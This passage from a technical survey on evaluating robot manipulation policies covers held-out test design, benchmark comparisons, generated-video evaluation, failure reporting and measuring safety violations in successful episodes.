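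Both tests require independent trials under stable conditions, and neither corrects for using the same trials to choose the checkpoint. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues warn that statistical significance can become a target under Goodhart's law. A lab that makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good policies, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one false "improvement" to publish. Testing each comparison at the 0.25% level keeps the total risk to 5% but requires more trials.

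## Testing on held-out conditions

More trials make a success rate more precise, but only for the conditions the lab tests. To estimate O, the success rate on omitted cases, a lab has to hold out some conditions and test the policy on them.

### Planning the test

A lab that wants its cup policy to work in ordinary kitchens should start by writing down the intended range of use, such as "mugs under 400 grams, on open shelves between 80 and 160 cm high, in daylight or lamplight". Otherwise, nobody can tell which cases the test leaves out.

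The lab then lists the factors that vary within this range and decides which values to hold out. It should hold out every episode that uses certain mugs or kitchens, instead of random episodes. If the same mug appears in training and in the test, a high score is weak evidence about other mugs. New draws from LIBERO's official generator revealed little for the same reason.

The lab needs to split the held-out values again. With 15 held-out mugs, it might use 5 for validation and 10 for the final test. It can test on the validation mugs as often as it likes while it chooses checkpoints and settings. It should run the final test only once, after it has stopped changing the policy. If it then uses the result to improve the policy, it needs new mugs for the next final test.

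The number of mugs usually matters more than the number of trials per mug. Suppose the true success rate varies between mugs with a standard deviation σ, and the lab tests k mugs n times each. The standard error of its estimate for all such mugs is

SE = √(σ²/k + v/(kn))

where v is the average variance of a single trial. If σ is 20 points and the average success rate is 70%, v is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.2² = 0.17. Three mugs with 100 trials each give a standard error of about 12 points, while 30 mugs with 10 trials each give about 4. Both tests take 300 trials. More trials on the same three mugs would barely help, because the uncertainty comes from having only three mugs.

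### Which changes to test

Labs have mostly chosen their own lists of factors, so their claims about generalization are hard to compare. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common list called STAR-Gen. It starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classifies changes to that task. A change is visual if it alters the initial camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioral if an expert would have to move differently.

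Changing the plate's color is a visual change. Rewording the instruction as "Put the orange object on the plate" is a semantic change, and using a carrot that looks the same but weighs more is a behavioral one. Moving the carrot is both visual and behavioral. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini, in both the scene and the instruction, is all three. These properties can combine in seven ways, and STAR-Gen divides the seven categories into 22 axes, such as viewpoint, object pose and rephrased language.

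To try out the taxonomy, Gao and colleagues tested three VLAs at a physical toy sink. They used four base tasks and 55 changed versions that covered 13 axes, with five trials per VLA in each condition, for a total of 885. They defined each change relative to demonstrations recorded at the same sink. This gave them more control than copying a scene from someone else's dataset, where the copy may differ from the original in unintended ways.

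The policies performed better under purely visual changes than under changes that required new motions, except when the camera moved. They performed poorly under most changes of instruction. Five trials are far too few to judge a single condition, so these results are best read by category.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether models that did well on one axis did well on others. The average correlation was 0.84 between visual axes and 0.02 between axes from different categories. Semantic axes didn't correlate with one another either (−0.07), perhaps because understanding a synonym and knowing which object is orange are different skills. These figures are rough because they come from only a few models, but they suggest that a lab short of time could skip some of the visual axes. They also suggest that results with a new tablecloth can't be used to predict how the policy handles a new instruction.

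The kind of held-out test determines what a lab can conclude from a good result:

| Test | Example for the cup policy | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| New draws from the training range | A familiar mug at a position between those in the demonstrations | The policy has not just memorized particular episodes |
| One changed factor | A new mug, with everything else as in training | The policy copes with changes of that kind and size |
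| Several changed factors | A new mug, a higher shelf and a moved camera | The policy copes with changes that occur together, as they do in a new home |
| A new task | "Put the cup in the sink", never demonstrated | The policy can use its skills for a goal it has not practiced |

Test results depend on the size of a change as well as its kind. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) moved the camera by about 2.5 feet, the object by about 6 inches and the table's height by 1 inch. Their policies were most sensitive to the object's position, slightly less to the camera's and least to the table's height. They note that smaller movements of the object could have made the policies look insensitive to its position.

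### The cost of combinations

Suppose the lab varies four factors (mug, shelf height, camera and wording) and tests three values of each. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so testing each one ten times takes 810 trials. At a minute per trial, that is 13.5 hours for one policy. If the lab instead starts from a base condition and changes one factor at a time, it needs only 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 conditions, or 90 trials, which take an hour and a half.

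The shorter test can't detect interactions between changes, because none of the nine conditions contains two changes at once. For example, the policy might handle a high shelf by using the wrist camera and a tall mug by using the main camera, but fail when a tall mug blocks the wrist camera's view of a high shelf.

A lab can cover every pair of values without testing more conditions. An orthogonal array, a standard tool in experimental design, arranges four factors with three values each into nine conditions so that each value of one factor appears with each value of any other exactly once. This test would include the tall mug on the high shelf. But several factors change between any two conditions, so a failure is harder to trace to its cause, and the lab would have to follow up with more targeted trials.

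Studies differ on how much the interactions matter. Liao and colleagues found that the effects of their three factors roughly added up. If moving the camera lowers success by 20 points and changing the table height lowers it by 10, the two together lower it by about 30. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on LIBERO-Plus and found that success fell further than their independence formula predicted. Both results can be right, because that formula multiplies success rates. In the earlier example, with success rates of 60% and 80% after single changes, it predicted 48% for both together, whereas adding the losses predicts 40%. A lab could therefore change one factor at a time, add up the losses and test a few combinations to check the prediction. Adding losses can't work for many large changes at once, since success can't fall below zero.

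### Letting earlier results choose the next trial

Many trials in a full grid are unnecessary because the lab could have guessed their results from neighboring conditions. Liao and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to choose which conditions to test. They fine-tuned the VLA π0 for three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. The object could be at any of 121 positions on the table, with three table heights and three camera positions. The demonstrations left out half of the table, one height and one camera position.

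The procedure starts with 30 randomly chosen trials. Their results are used to train a surrogate model, which predicts the policy's score in any condition. An acquisition function then rates how informative each untested condition would be. The robot runs the highest-rated condition, the surrogate is updated with the result, and the cycle repeats until the lab has used its 100 trials.

In the version that worked best, the surrogate is a group of small neural networks that learn from the same results but start from different random weights. The acquisition function is called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. For a condition x and the results so far, D, it calculates

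BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − E[H[y | x, ω, D]]

where y is the outcome, ω stands for the parameters of one network, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose every network gives the robot a 50% chance of success. The combined prediction then has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each network's own, and BALD is zero. The networks agree that the outcome is a coin toss, so a trial would teach them little. If half of the networks are certain of success and the other half certain of failure, the combined prediction still has 1 bit of entropy, but each network's own has none. BALD is then 1 bit, and a trial would show which networks are wrong.

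To measure the savings, Liao and colleagues first ran all 2,331 reachable conditions once each on the physical robot, then replayed the selection procedure on the recorded results. Measured by prediction error, the active methods typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best result that random selection achieved within 100 trials. Random selection still performed well, and some of the active methods' advantage may come from their using several types of surrogate, while random selection always used one. At a minute per trial, the saving is only 20 to 40 minutes per task, but it would matter more for a test with longer episodes or more factors.

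An earlier paper, *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025), uses a similar method to choose which policy to test on which task next, taking into account the time and effort each experiment requires.

### Searching for the edge of failure

A lab may care more about the conditions in which a robot starts to fail than about its average success rate. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) looks for those conditions in simulation by varying eight properties of a pick-and-place task, including the object's weight, size and friction and the number of obstacles. The robot runs a hand-written program, not a learned policy.

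The first stage spreads 10,000 trials evenly over the whole range. For each property, Kim then finds the values at which the robot succeeded 30 to 70% of the time, and runs 10,000 more trials where these ranges overlap. A statistical model fitted to all 20,000 trials places the 50% boundary for an object of mass m, in kilograms, at a friction coefficient of

μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

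A 100-gram object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43, and a 1-kilogram object needs about 0.82. Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match the formula. The result is easy to use because a factory can measure friction and weight before it assigns a part to the robot.

There is less evidence that the second stage found the boundary efficiently. Adding its data raised the AUROC for predicting failures from 0.754 to 0.780, but also doubled the amount of data. The second stage covered 31.1% of the boundary zone, less than the roughly 40% Kim expected from uniform sampling within the narrowed ranges. One possible reason is that the method picks a range for each property separately. A robot may be able to handle a slippery object if it is light but not if it is heavy, and averaging over all weights hides this difference.

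Kim also tested seven VLAs on 68 industrial scenes, and none ever succeeded. One of them, a version of GR00T N1.6, had scored 97.65% on a LIBERO suite. Kim attributes the drop to the change of simulator, but the objects, cameras and layouts changed too, so we can't tell from this experiment which change caused it. Since every policy scored zero, they also can't be ranked by success rate. Kim ranks them by a "confidence score" instead. GR00T scored 49 out of 100 on it because it finished quickly and never collided with anything, though it missed every grasp.

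### From hard cases to an average

The same robot program succeeded in 33.3% of trials in Kim's first stage and 63.9% in the second. The first stage included many hopeless conditions, and the second left most of them out by moving toward the boundary. Kim ran equal numbers of trials in both stages, so the combined success rate is the midpoint, 48.6%.

To get an average for actual use, a lab has to weight each trial by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often condition x occurs in use and q(x) is how often the test sampled it. Suppose 80% of the cup policy's work is easy, with a success rate of 95%, and 20% is hard, with a success rate of 40%. Its success rate in use is then 84%. A lab that wants to study failures might run 20 easy trials and 80 hard ones, and it would expect 19 + 32 = 51 successes in 100 trials. Each easy trial should count 0.8/0.2 = 4 times and each hard one 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times,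 which gives 19 × 4 + 32 × 0.25 = 84 successes per 100 trials.

Reweighting removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. Here the standard error is about 4.0 points, compared with 2.9 if the lab had run 80 easy and 20 hard trials. Reweighting also can't estimate success in conditions the test never sampled. Every scene in Kim's second stage contained at least one obstacle, so reweighting that stage alone can't estimate success on a clear table. The first stage's 33.3% is an average over ranges that Kim chose, so it may not apply to a factory that handles only light, rough boxes.

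Liao and colleagues instead use the selected trials to train the surrogate, then average its predictions over the whole grid, so each region counts in proportion to its size, regardless of how many trials it received. The average is then only as good as the surrogate's predictions.

### Three sources of unseen conditions

Most labs can't build dozens of kitchens, so they rely on benchmarks for conditions they haven't seen.

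*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate test scenes. The model receives a theme such as "messy counter" and a catalog of objects, and plans which objects go where. A solver turns the plan into positions, and a physics simulation checks that everything stays in place. If an apple rolls off its plate, for example, the language model receives an error message and revises the plan. The published benchmark has 120 pick-and-place tasks that the team selected by hand. The policies tested in the paper were fine-tuned on recordings of physical robots, so they had not been trained in the simulator.

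The best of them, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of episodes with the standard instructions and 15.3% with vaguer ones for the same tasks. In November 2026, NVIDIA's leaderboard for RoboLab looked very different:

| Policy | All tasks (%) | Simple tasks (%) | Complex tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 79.1 |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1 | 59.4 | 50.6 |
| BiMind v0.5 | 49.2 | 51.6 | 32.4 |
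| π0.5 | 28.0 | 29.7 | 13.5 |
| π0 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 |

The leaderboard lists AMP1 and SenseNova-RoboRSI as language-model agents. BiMind v0.5 is the highest-scoring vision-language-action model (VLA). With 3,000 episodes, AMP1's lead is far too large to be sampling noise. But the tasks are public, and a success rate doesn't show whether a team tuned its system on them. NVIDIA has paused new submissions while it revises the process.

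*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on designed tasks, with 42 in simulation and 18 on three kinds of physical robot. The simulated tasks fall into five groups: generalization, memory, precision, long tasks and open-ended instructions. The 12 generalization tasks change the background, lighting, clutter and target object, with up to 25 extra objects on the table. In one memory task, an object passes on a conveyor belt and disappears, and the robot later has to pick a matching one.

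For the physical tests, labs connect their policies remotely to robots with a standard setup, lighting and reset procedure. The team integrated 30 policies into a shared interface, and a non-profit foundation maintains the leaderboard without commercial funding. Policies can still improve a lot on the simulated tasks, since the best one scored only 40% on the 11 that Song and colleagues rescored with the corrected checkers.

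In RoboArena, volunteers in different places choose their own tasks and scenes, run two policies in each and record which did better. *RoboArena* (2025) reports more than 600 such episodes with seven policies, and a more accurate ranking than conventional centralized tests gave. Because both policies face the same scene, an unusually hard one doesn't favor either. No lab can train on the exact test, since it doesn't exist until a volunteer sets it up. But the volunteers' choices may differ from what a robot would meet in a kitchen or a factory. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* points out that remote control also rules out some tasks, because of the delay between the robot and the policy.

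### Rankings and absolute rates

Yang, Dagli and colleagues compared RoboLab with RoboArena on the four policies tested on both. The two benchmarks ranked the policies in the same order (a rank correlation of 1.00), and the linear correlation between their scores was 0.68. Two unrelated rankings of four policies would match one time in 24, so the agreement is encouraging but far from conclusive. The best of the four had a success rate of 28%. Thirteen entries now rank above it on the RoboLab leaderboard, and the comparison provides no evidence about their order. A relationship that holds among weak policies may not hold among much stronger ones, as in extremal Goodhart.

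The agreement also can't show that RoboLab's success rates are right. RoboArena reports Elo scores, which come from chess and depend only on how often one policy beats another. Suppose policy A succeeds 20% of the time and policy B 10%, and evaluators choose at random when both succeed or both fail. They will then prefer A in

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 55%

of comparisons. If A succeeds 90% of the time and B 80%, the result is also 55%. The Elo difference is about 35 points in both cases, although one pair of policies nearly always fails and the other usually succeeds. Real evaluators can also see which failure came closer, but their preferences still don't reveal how often a robot finishes the job.

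### Testing in generated video

Some labs now test policies without a robot or a physics simulator. A video-prediction model takes the current camera images and the policy's planned motions and generates the images that should follow. The policy plans its next motions from those images, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends.

*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model on 381 hours of a physical robot clearing tables. Small errors in the images can build up until the video no longer reflects the robot's commands. To catch this, the model also estimates the robot's motions from the images it generated. If these estimates differ too much from the commanded motions, the episode stops.

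The team tested seven versions of π0.5 on the robot and in generated video. People who didn't know which videos were real judged whether the robot had followed the instruction, lifted the object and put it in the right place. Testing in generated video therefore saves robot time but still needs human judges.

| Task | Correlation with physical results | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|
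| Clearing tables, as in training | 0.984 | 0.022 |
| The same with destinations swapped | 0.870 | 0.171 |

On the familiar task, the video results could nearly replace the physical test. When the destinations were swapped, the ranking error rose to 17 points, barely better than the 18 points for Ctrl-World, an earlier method. This second task still used the same objects and similar motions, so results in a new kitchen could be much harder to predict. The video model is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which is where a lab most needs held-out tests.

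The correlations may be inflated because each combines seven policies with three criteria. If lifting is easier than placing for every policy, a video model that reproduces this difference will show a high correlation even if its scores don't distinguish the policies. All seven policies share one architecture, so it is unclear how well the method would compare different architectures.

Training data can cause a further bias. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, note that robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so video models are trained on few examples of failed grasps. Such a model could show a mug rising with the gripper when a real one would have slipped. The team alters the motions in successful recordings and rewards its model for video that follows the altered motions and looks physically plausible. No recordings show what the altered motions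 would really have caused, so the plausibility reward could be inaccurate for the same failures.

### When the test is no longer held out

Labs can optimize for any public set of test scenes, as they already do to some extent with LIBERO-Plus. They also have many benchmarks to choose from, and *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* warns that they can report the ones on which their own model does best. Crowdsourced tests are harder to optimize for, but it is still possible. The same commentary mentions the language model Llama 4, whose developers appear to have tuned it for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers.

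Keeping the test secret slows this down but makes the results less useful. A lab that learns only that its policy scored 42% can't tell whether the policy missed grasps or misunderstood instructions. Organizers can compromise by publishing the episodes from each test after retiring it, then drawing new conditions. Chen, Chen and colleagues plan to keep updating RoboDojo's test cases. New conditions may be easier, so scores from different rounds are comparable only if the organizers rerun some of the old policies on the new conditions.

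A lab may also be wrong about what its policy was trained on. It can keep a mug out of its own demonstrations, but the policy may have started from a model trained on millions of internet images and a large shared collection of robot recordings. Gao and colleagues limited this risk by using only one public robot dataset and their own demonstrations, though the underlying vision-language models were trained on internet data. Earlier robot recordings are the greater concern, because a picture of a mug doesn't teach a robot how to grasp it. If a lab can't search the pretraining data, it can say only that it held the mug out of fine-tuning.

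### Conditions nobody listed

A held-out test covers only the factors someone thought to vary. Gao and colleagues argue that their seven categories are complete because they include every combination of changes to images, instructions and required motions. They drew their list of 22 axes from experience and say others may need to extend it. Even with more than 1,600 physical trials in two studies, they tested only 14 of the axes. They also left out challenges specific to long tasks, such as doing the steps in a new order. RoboDojo's conveyor task depends on the robot's memory, which isn't one of the 22 axes either.

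Some factors become apparent only after they cause failures, as in the reorganized lab where the shirt-folding policy of Kress-Gazit and colleagues stopped working.

Broad coverage still limits how far off the result can be. If the factors cover 90% of the situations the robot will meet, and it succeeds in 80% of those, its overall success rate must lie between 72% and 82%. If they cover only 60%, the range is 48% to 88%.

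## Reporting how a robot fails

A success rate treats all failures alike, and all successes too. Suppose a lab runs two cup policies for 100 episodes each and gets these invented results:

| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on the shelf, nothing else disturbed | 78 | 61 |
| Cup on the shelf, but another object knocked over | 2 | 19 |
| Failure: the robot stopped short | 17 | 4 |
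| Failure: the robot shelved the wrong object | 2 | 9 |
| Failure: the robot hit something | 1 | 7 |

Both policies succeed 80% of the time. Policy A's failures are mostly harmless, because the cup is still on the table and someone can ask the robot to try again. Policy B leaves something for a person to clean up or put back in 35 episodes, compared with 5 for A. Even a careful list of B's failures would include only 16 of those 35, because the other 19 count as successes. The drawer policies tested on a physical arm also had similar success rates, but wrong-object failures more than doubled after training on a learned reward.

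### Similar scores, different failures

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that researchers describe both common and surprising failures, report how often each kind occurred, and show examples in images or video. In one of their physical tests, a two-armed robot had to put an energy bar on a tray. One policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, and six of its seven failures were missed grasps or early drops. The other policy succeeded in 14 trials. It picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

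Twenty trials per policy can't show which one succeeds more often, but they suggest that one is better at grasping. If both were equally good at it, and the team chose the category before seeing the results, chance would produce a split as uneven as six to zero only about 2% of the time. A developer would work on grasping for one policy and placing for the other. Neither number measures side effects, because the team's success criterion ignored collisions with other items.

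Another test compared six policies trained on the same demonstrations of pushing a bowl of fake fruit. The fifth policy missed the bowl nine times on its approach, while the first three never did. Since the demonstrations were the same, a developer could look for the cause in the policies' designs or pretraining.

Failure records can also show that a low-scoring policy has learned most of a task. One pancake policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It then picked up the pancake in only 5 trials.

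### Building the report

For the pancake test, the evaluator filled out a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions such as "Robot flipped pancake?" and "Robot collided with anything?" A lab can find most of its questions in a few practice runs and should settle the list before the real test. If it chooses categories after seeing the results, it can group the failures in a way that makes its own policy look better, even without meaning to.

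The labels should describe what an observer can see. "The gripper closed beside the cup" is an observation, whereas "the policy misjudged the distance" is a guess about the cause and belongs in a separate note. An episode may need several labels. A record of the cup test might look like this, with severity running from 0 (nothing to undo) through 1 (something to put back) and 2 (damage) to 3 (possible injury):

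| Episode | Condition | Cup on shelf | Labels | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Tall mug, high shelf | No | Dropped the cup; hit a glass | 2 |
| 42 | Tall mug, high shelf | Yes | Pushed a plate aside | 1 |
| 43 | Short mug, low shelf | No | Stopped short | 0 |
| 44 | Short mug, low shelf | Yes | Unexpected: leaned on the shelf | 1 |

Because an episode can have several labels, the label counts can add up to more than the number of episodes, so the report should also give the number of episodes with at least one harmful event. It should break the counts down by condition, since ten broken glasses mean something different if all ten involved the high shelf. Evaluators can use the "unexpected" label for events that fit no other category. If several of these events look alike, the lab can add a category for them before its next test.

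Two people should label the episodes without seeing each other's answers. Their raw agreement can be misleading if the event is rare. Suppose each marks 10 of 100 episodes as harmful, but only five episodes appear on both lists. They gave the same answer 90 times, yet two people who each picked 10 episodes at random would agree about 82 times. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

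A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.44 suggests that the lab hasn't defined "harmful" clearly enough.

Finally, the lab should publish the video and result of every episode. Readers who care about a different kind of harm can then apply their own labels, and anyone can compare policies episode by episode, which averages don't allow.

### Progress, smoothness and coordination

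Simulators can record much of this automatically. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) has eight tasks for two-armed robots, such as lifting a tray or packing a box. Besides success, it records how many stages of the task the robot completes, how long the robot takes and how far its arms travel. It also counts collisions and slips, and measures jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, as a sign of unsteady motion. To assess coordination, it compares the two arms' speeds and the heights of the two grippers.

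Across the eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons on the other measures. In the box task, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of episodes and a smaller policy, ACT, in 48%, a difference well within sampling error. But under ACT, the robot's motion had a quarter of the jerk, and its hands traveled 1.7 meters instead of 4.6. In the block-stacking task, two policies had success rates of 4% and 6%, but the robot's links collided with each other 23.6 times per episode under one and 2.0 times under the other.

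The stage records help most when nearly every episode fails. In the box task, GR00T N1.6 made no measurable progress in 66% of episodes. ACT's failures were spread across the gripping and closing stages, so it had several smaller problems rather than one that stopped it at the start.

Wang, Ung and colleagues also compared how well each measure separates the policies, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across policies divided by the mean). Success rate had the highest coefficient, at least 1 in every condition, followed by task progress and self-collisions. This is a good reason to keep the success rate in a failure report.

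The coefficient tends to be higher for quantities with a small average, though, and most of these policies usually failed. On the handover task, the six policies' success rates ranged from 0 to 40% and averaged 11%, which gives a coefficient of about 1.3. Failure rates describe the same results but give a coefficient of about 0.15. The finding also may not apply to LIBERO, where many policies have nearly the same success rate.

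The other measures need interpretation too. RoboEval treats a smaller difference in speed between the arms as better coordination, so a slow policy can look better coordinated than a skilled person. When lifting a pot, people controlling the robot averaged a difference of 0.49 meters per second, while ACT averaged 0.19 and succeeded only 44% of the time. The people were several times faster, and fast arms can differ more in speed.

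### A separate score for each requirement

Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, present a tool that tracks how close a simulated robot comes to meeting each requirement. It uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. If a mug must be within 30 mm of a plate's center, a mug 12 mm away scores +18 and one 45 mm away scores −15. A requirement that must hold throughout an episode gets its lowest score at any moment. Two requirements φ₁ and φ₂ that must both hold get the lower of their scores:

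ρ(φ₁ and φ₂) = min(ρ(φ₁), ρ(φ₂))

The combined score doesn't show which requirement failed, so the tool also reports each one separately. Mensah and Kress-Gazit demonstrate this on a RoboDojo task in which the robot has to stack three bowls and return its arms to their starting position. The benchmark awards 100 points for finishing and 15 if any two bowls are stacked upright with the gripper open. π0.5 finished on 19 of 25 layouts and got 15 points on each of the other six. In one of the six, the robot had stacked the bowls but hadn't returned its arms, which someone who only wants stacked bowls would probably count as a success. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over. The other four had both problems.

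The scores also show which failures are near misses. On a LIBERO task with two mugs and two plates, all five of π0.5's failures were within 4 mm of the threshold, and in each one both mugs stood on their plates. If those episodes count as successes, its success rate rises from 90% to 100%.

Successes on the same task can be just as doubtful. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let OpenVLA-OFT continue for one second after each of its 47 successes, and the goal held for the whole second in only 16. In one episode, the robot was still holding the mug when the benchmark recorded a success, and it then lifted the mug off the plate. Some of the other 31 episodes might have ended well with more time, so the true success count is not necessarily 16.

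### Harm within successful episodes

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 policies on LIBERO and RoboCasa365 against eight kinds of safety rule without changing the tasks. For example, contact forces must stay below 200 newtons, objects not involved in the task must move no more than 5 mm, and a carried object must not tilt more than 15 degrees. A rule applies only if the task doesn't require breaking it, so the robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

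Fifteen policies had success rates above 90% on LIBERO, but they broke at least one rule in 18 to 28% of all episodes. On RoboCasa365, the nine policies broke a rule in 38 to 56% of their *successful* episodes. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there, 81.9%, but ranked sixth by the share of episodes without a violation. It succeeded without breaking a rule in 44.2% of episodes, compared with 23.1% for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, which had a success rate of 43.1%. But it also succeeded while breaking a rule in 37.7% of episodes, compared with 20.0% for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1. Which policy is better depends on how serious those violations are.

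The percentages depend heavily on where the limits lie. Fan and colleagues recalculated the average share of successes with a violation under different limits:

| Limits | LIBERO (%) | RoboCasa365 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit lowered to 100 N | 37.2 | 71.1 |
| Standard limits, including 200 N | 19.6 | 45.9 |
| Force limit raised to 500 N | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| Force, movement, tilt and torque limits all relaxed | 2.4 | 19.0 |

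Moderate changes to the limits mostly preserved the ranking of the policies. But raising the force limit to 500 N made a different policy the safest in all five groups of tasks.

It isn't obvious which force limit is right. Fan and colleagues base their 200 N limit on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people, while Mensah and Kress-Gazit cite the same document for a limit of 140 N. Neither set of simulated scenes includes people. On a task that included turning on a stove, OpenVLA-OFT exceeded 140 N in 42 of its 49 successes and π0.5 in 47 of 50, always while a finger was pressing the stove's button. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit allowed forces of up to 280 N that fell below 140 N again within half a second, the violations dropped to 15 for OpenVLA-OFT and 12 for π0.5. Reporting only that π0.5 used "excessive force in 94% of successes" would mislead readers,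 because the robot was pressing a button.

Simulated forces are also imprecise, especially during short impacts. When Fan and colleagues ignored force peaks shorter than a tenth of a second, 26 to 46% of successful RoboCasa365 episodes still contained a violation. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode from every policy broke a rule, so the rule may not suit that task.

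There is much less evidence from physical robots. Fan and colleagues ran 40 trials on a small arm that had to put groceries in a box, and 4 of the 26 successes involved a violation. In all four, the object slipped or fell too early but still ended up in the box. The 95% interval for the true share of successes with a violation is 6 to 34%. A single author labeled each video once.

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) counts safety violations per opportunity, for example per grasp or per release. Otherwise a robot that picks up twice as many objects might look less safe only because it had twice as many chances to drop one. The risk per opportunity was 1.7 to 7 times higher in failed episodes than in successful ones. But on plating and serving tasks, it was higher in successful episodes (about 0.10 violations per opportunity) than in all episodes together (about 0.06), so a lab can't assume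 that eliminating failures would also eliminate violations.

Weak policies can also be unsafe. Fan and colleagues found violations in 58% of failed episodes, compared with 22% of successful ones. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark that reports success and safety separately, likewise describes weaker models as failing more dangerously.

### Failures that never occurred

Suppose the cup policy completes 50 independent trials without breaking anything. If the true rate of breakages is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%:

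(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

A common shortcut, 3/n, gives 6%. At a rate of 5.8%, a robot that does 20 chores a day would break something about once a day. To bring the limit down to 1%, the lab would need 299 trials without a breakage, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

In the pancake test, one policy had no collisions in 18 trials and another had two in 17, or 12%. The first result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%, so the test doesn't establish that the first policy is safer.

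The 6% limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the 50 trials cover five kinds of mug with ten trials each, the limit for any one kind is 26%. The trials give no statistical limit for a kind of mug the lab never tested, such as a glass one.

### Missing categories and new targets

Evaluators can count only the kinds of harm they thought to look for. Huang and colleagues check whether a robot touches a clean bowl after handling raw food. SafeVLA-Bench has no such rule, so a robot could contaminate a salad there without a recorded violation. SafeVLA-Bench also doesn't measure heat, actual spills or closeness to people, because the team didn't record the signals needed to do so. The "unexpected" label helps only if someone watches the episodes and recognizes the problem.

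If two people each spend two minutes watching and labeling each of 100 episodes, the work takes almost seven hours in total. A lab can save time by having the second person label only a random sample. Automatic monitoring adds little delay in simulation, where SPECOLA slowed the control loop by about 18%, but it relies on exact object positions and forces that most physical labs can't measure.

The extra measures can also mislead once labs optimize for them. Partial credit can favor a policy that never finishes, as on the whiteboard task. Under RoboDojo's scoring, a policy that always stacks two bowls and stops would average 15 points, while a policy that completes a tenth of its episodes and achieves nothing in the rest would average 10. A policy can also easily achieve low jerk and few collisions by hardly moving. Fan and colleagues checked for this and found that inaction explained very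 little of the safety they measured, but none of the policies they tested had been trained on the safety scores.

In a separate experiment, they trained π0.5 to prefer successful episodes without a violation to successful episodes with one. Over three training runs, the average share of episodes without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on new starting arrangements, while the success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. The same rules supplied the training labels and the final score, so the result doesn't show whether the robot also became safer in ways the rules don't cover. A lab could test that by keeping some categories of harm out of training, as it would with mugs, and checking whether those harms also become rarer.
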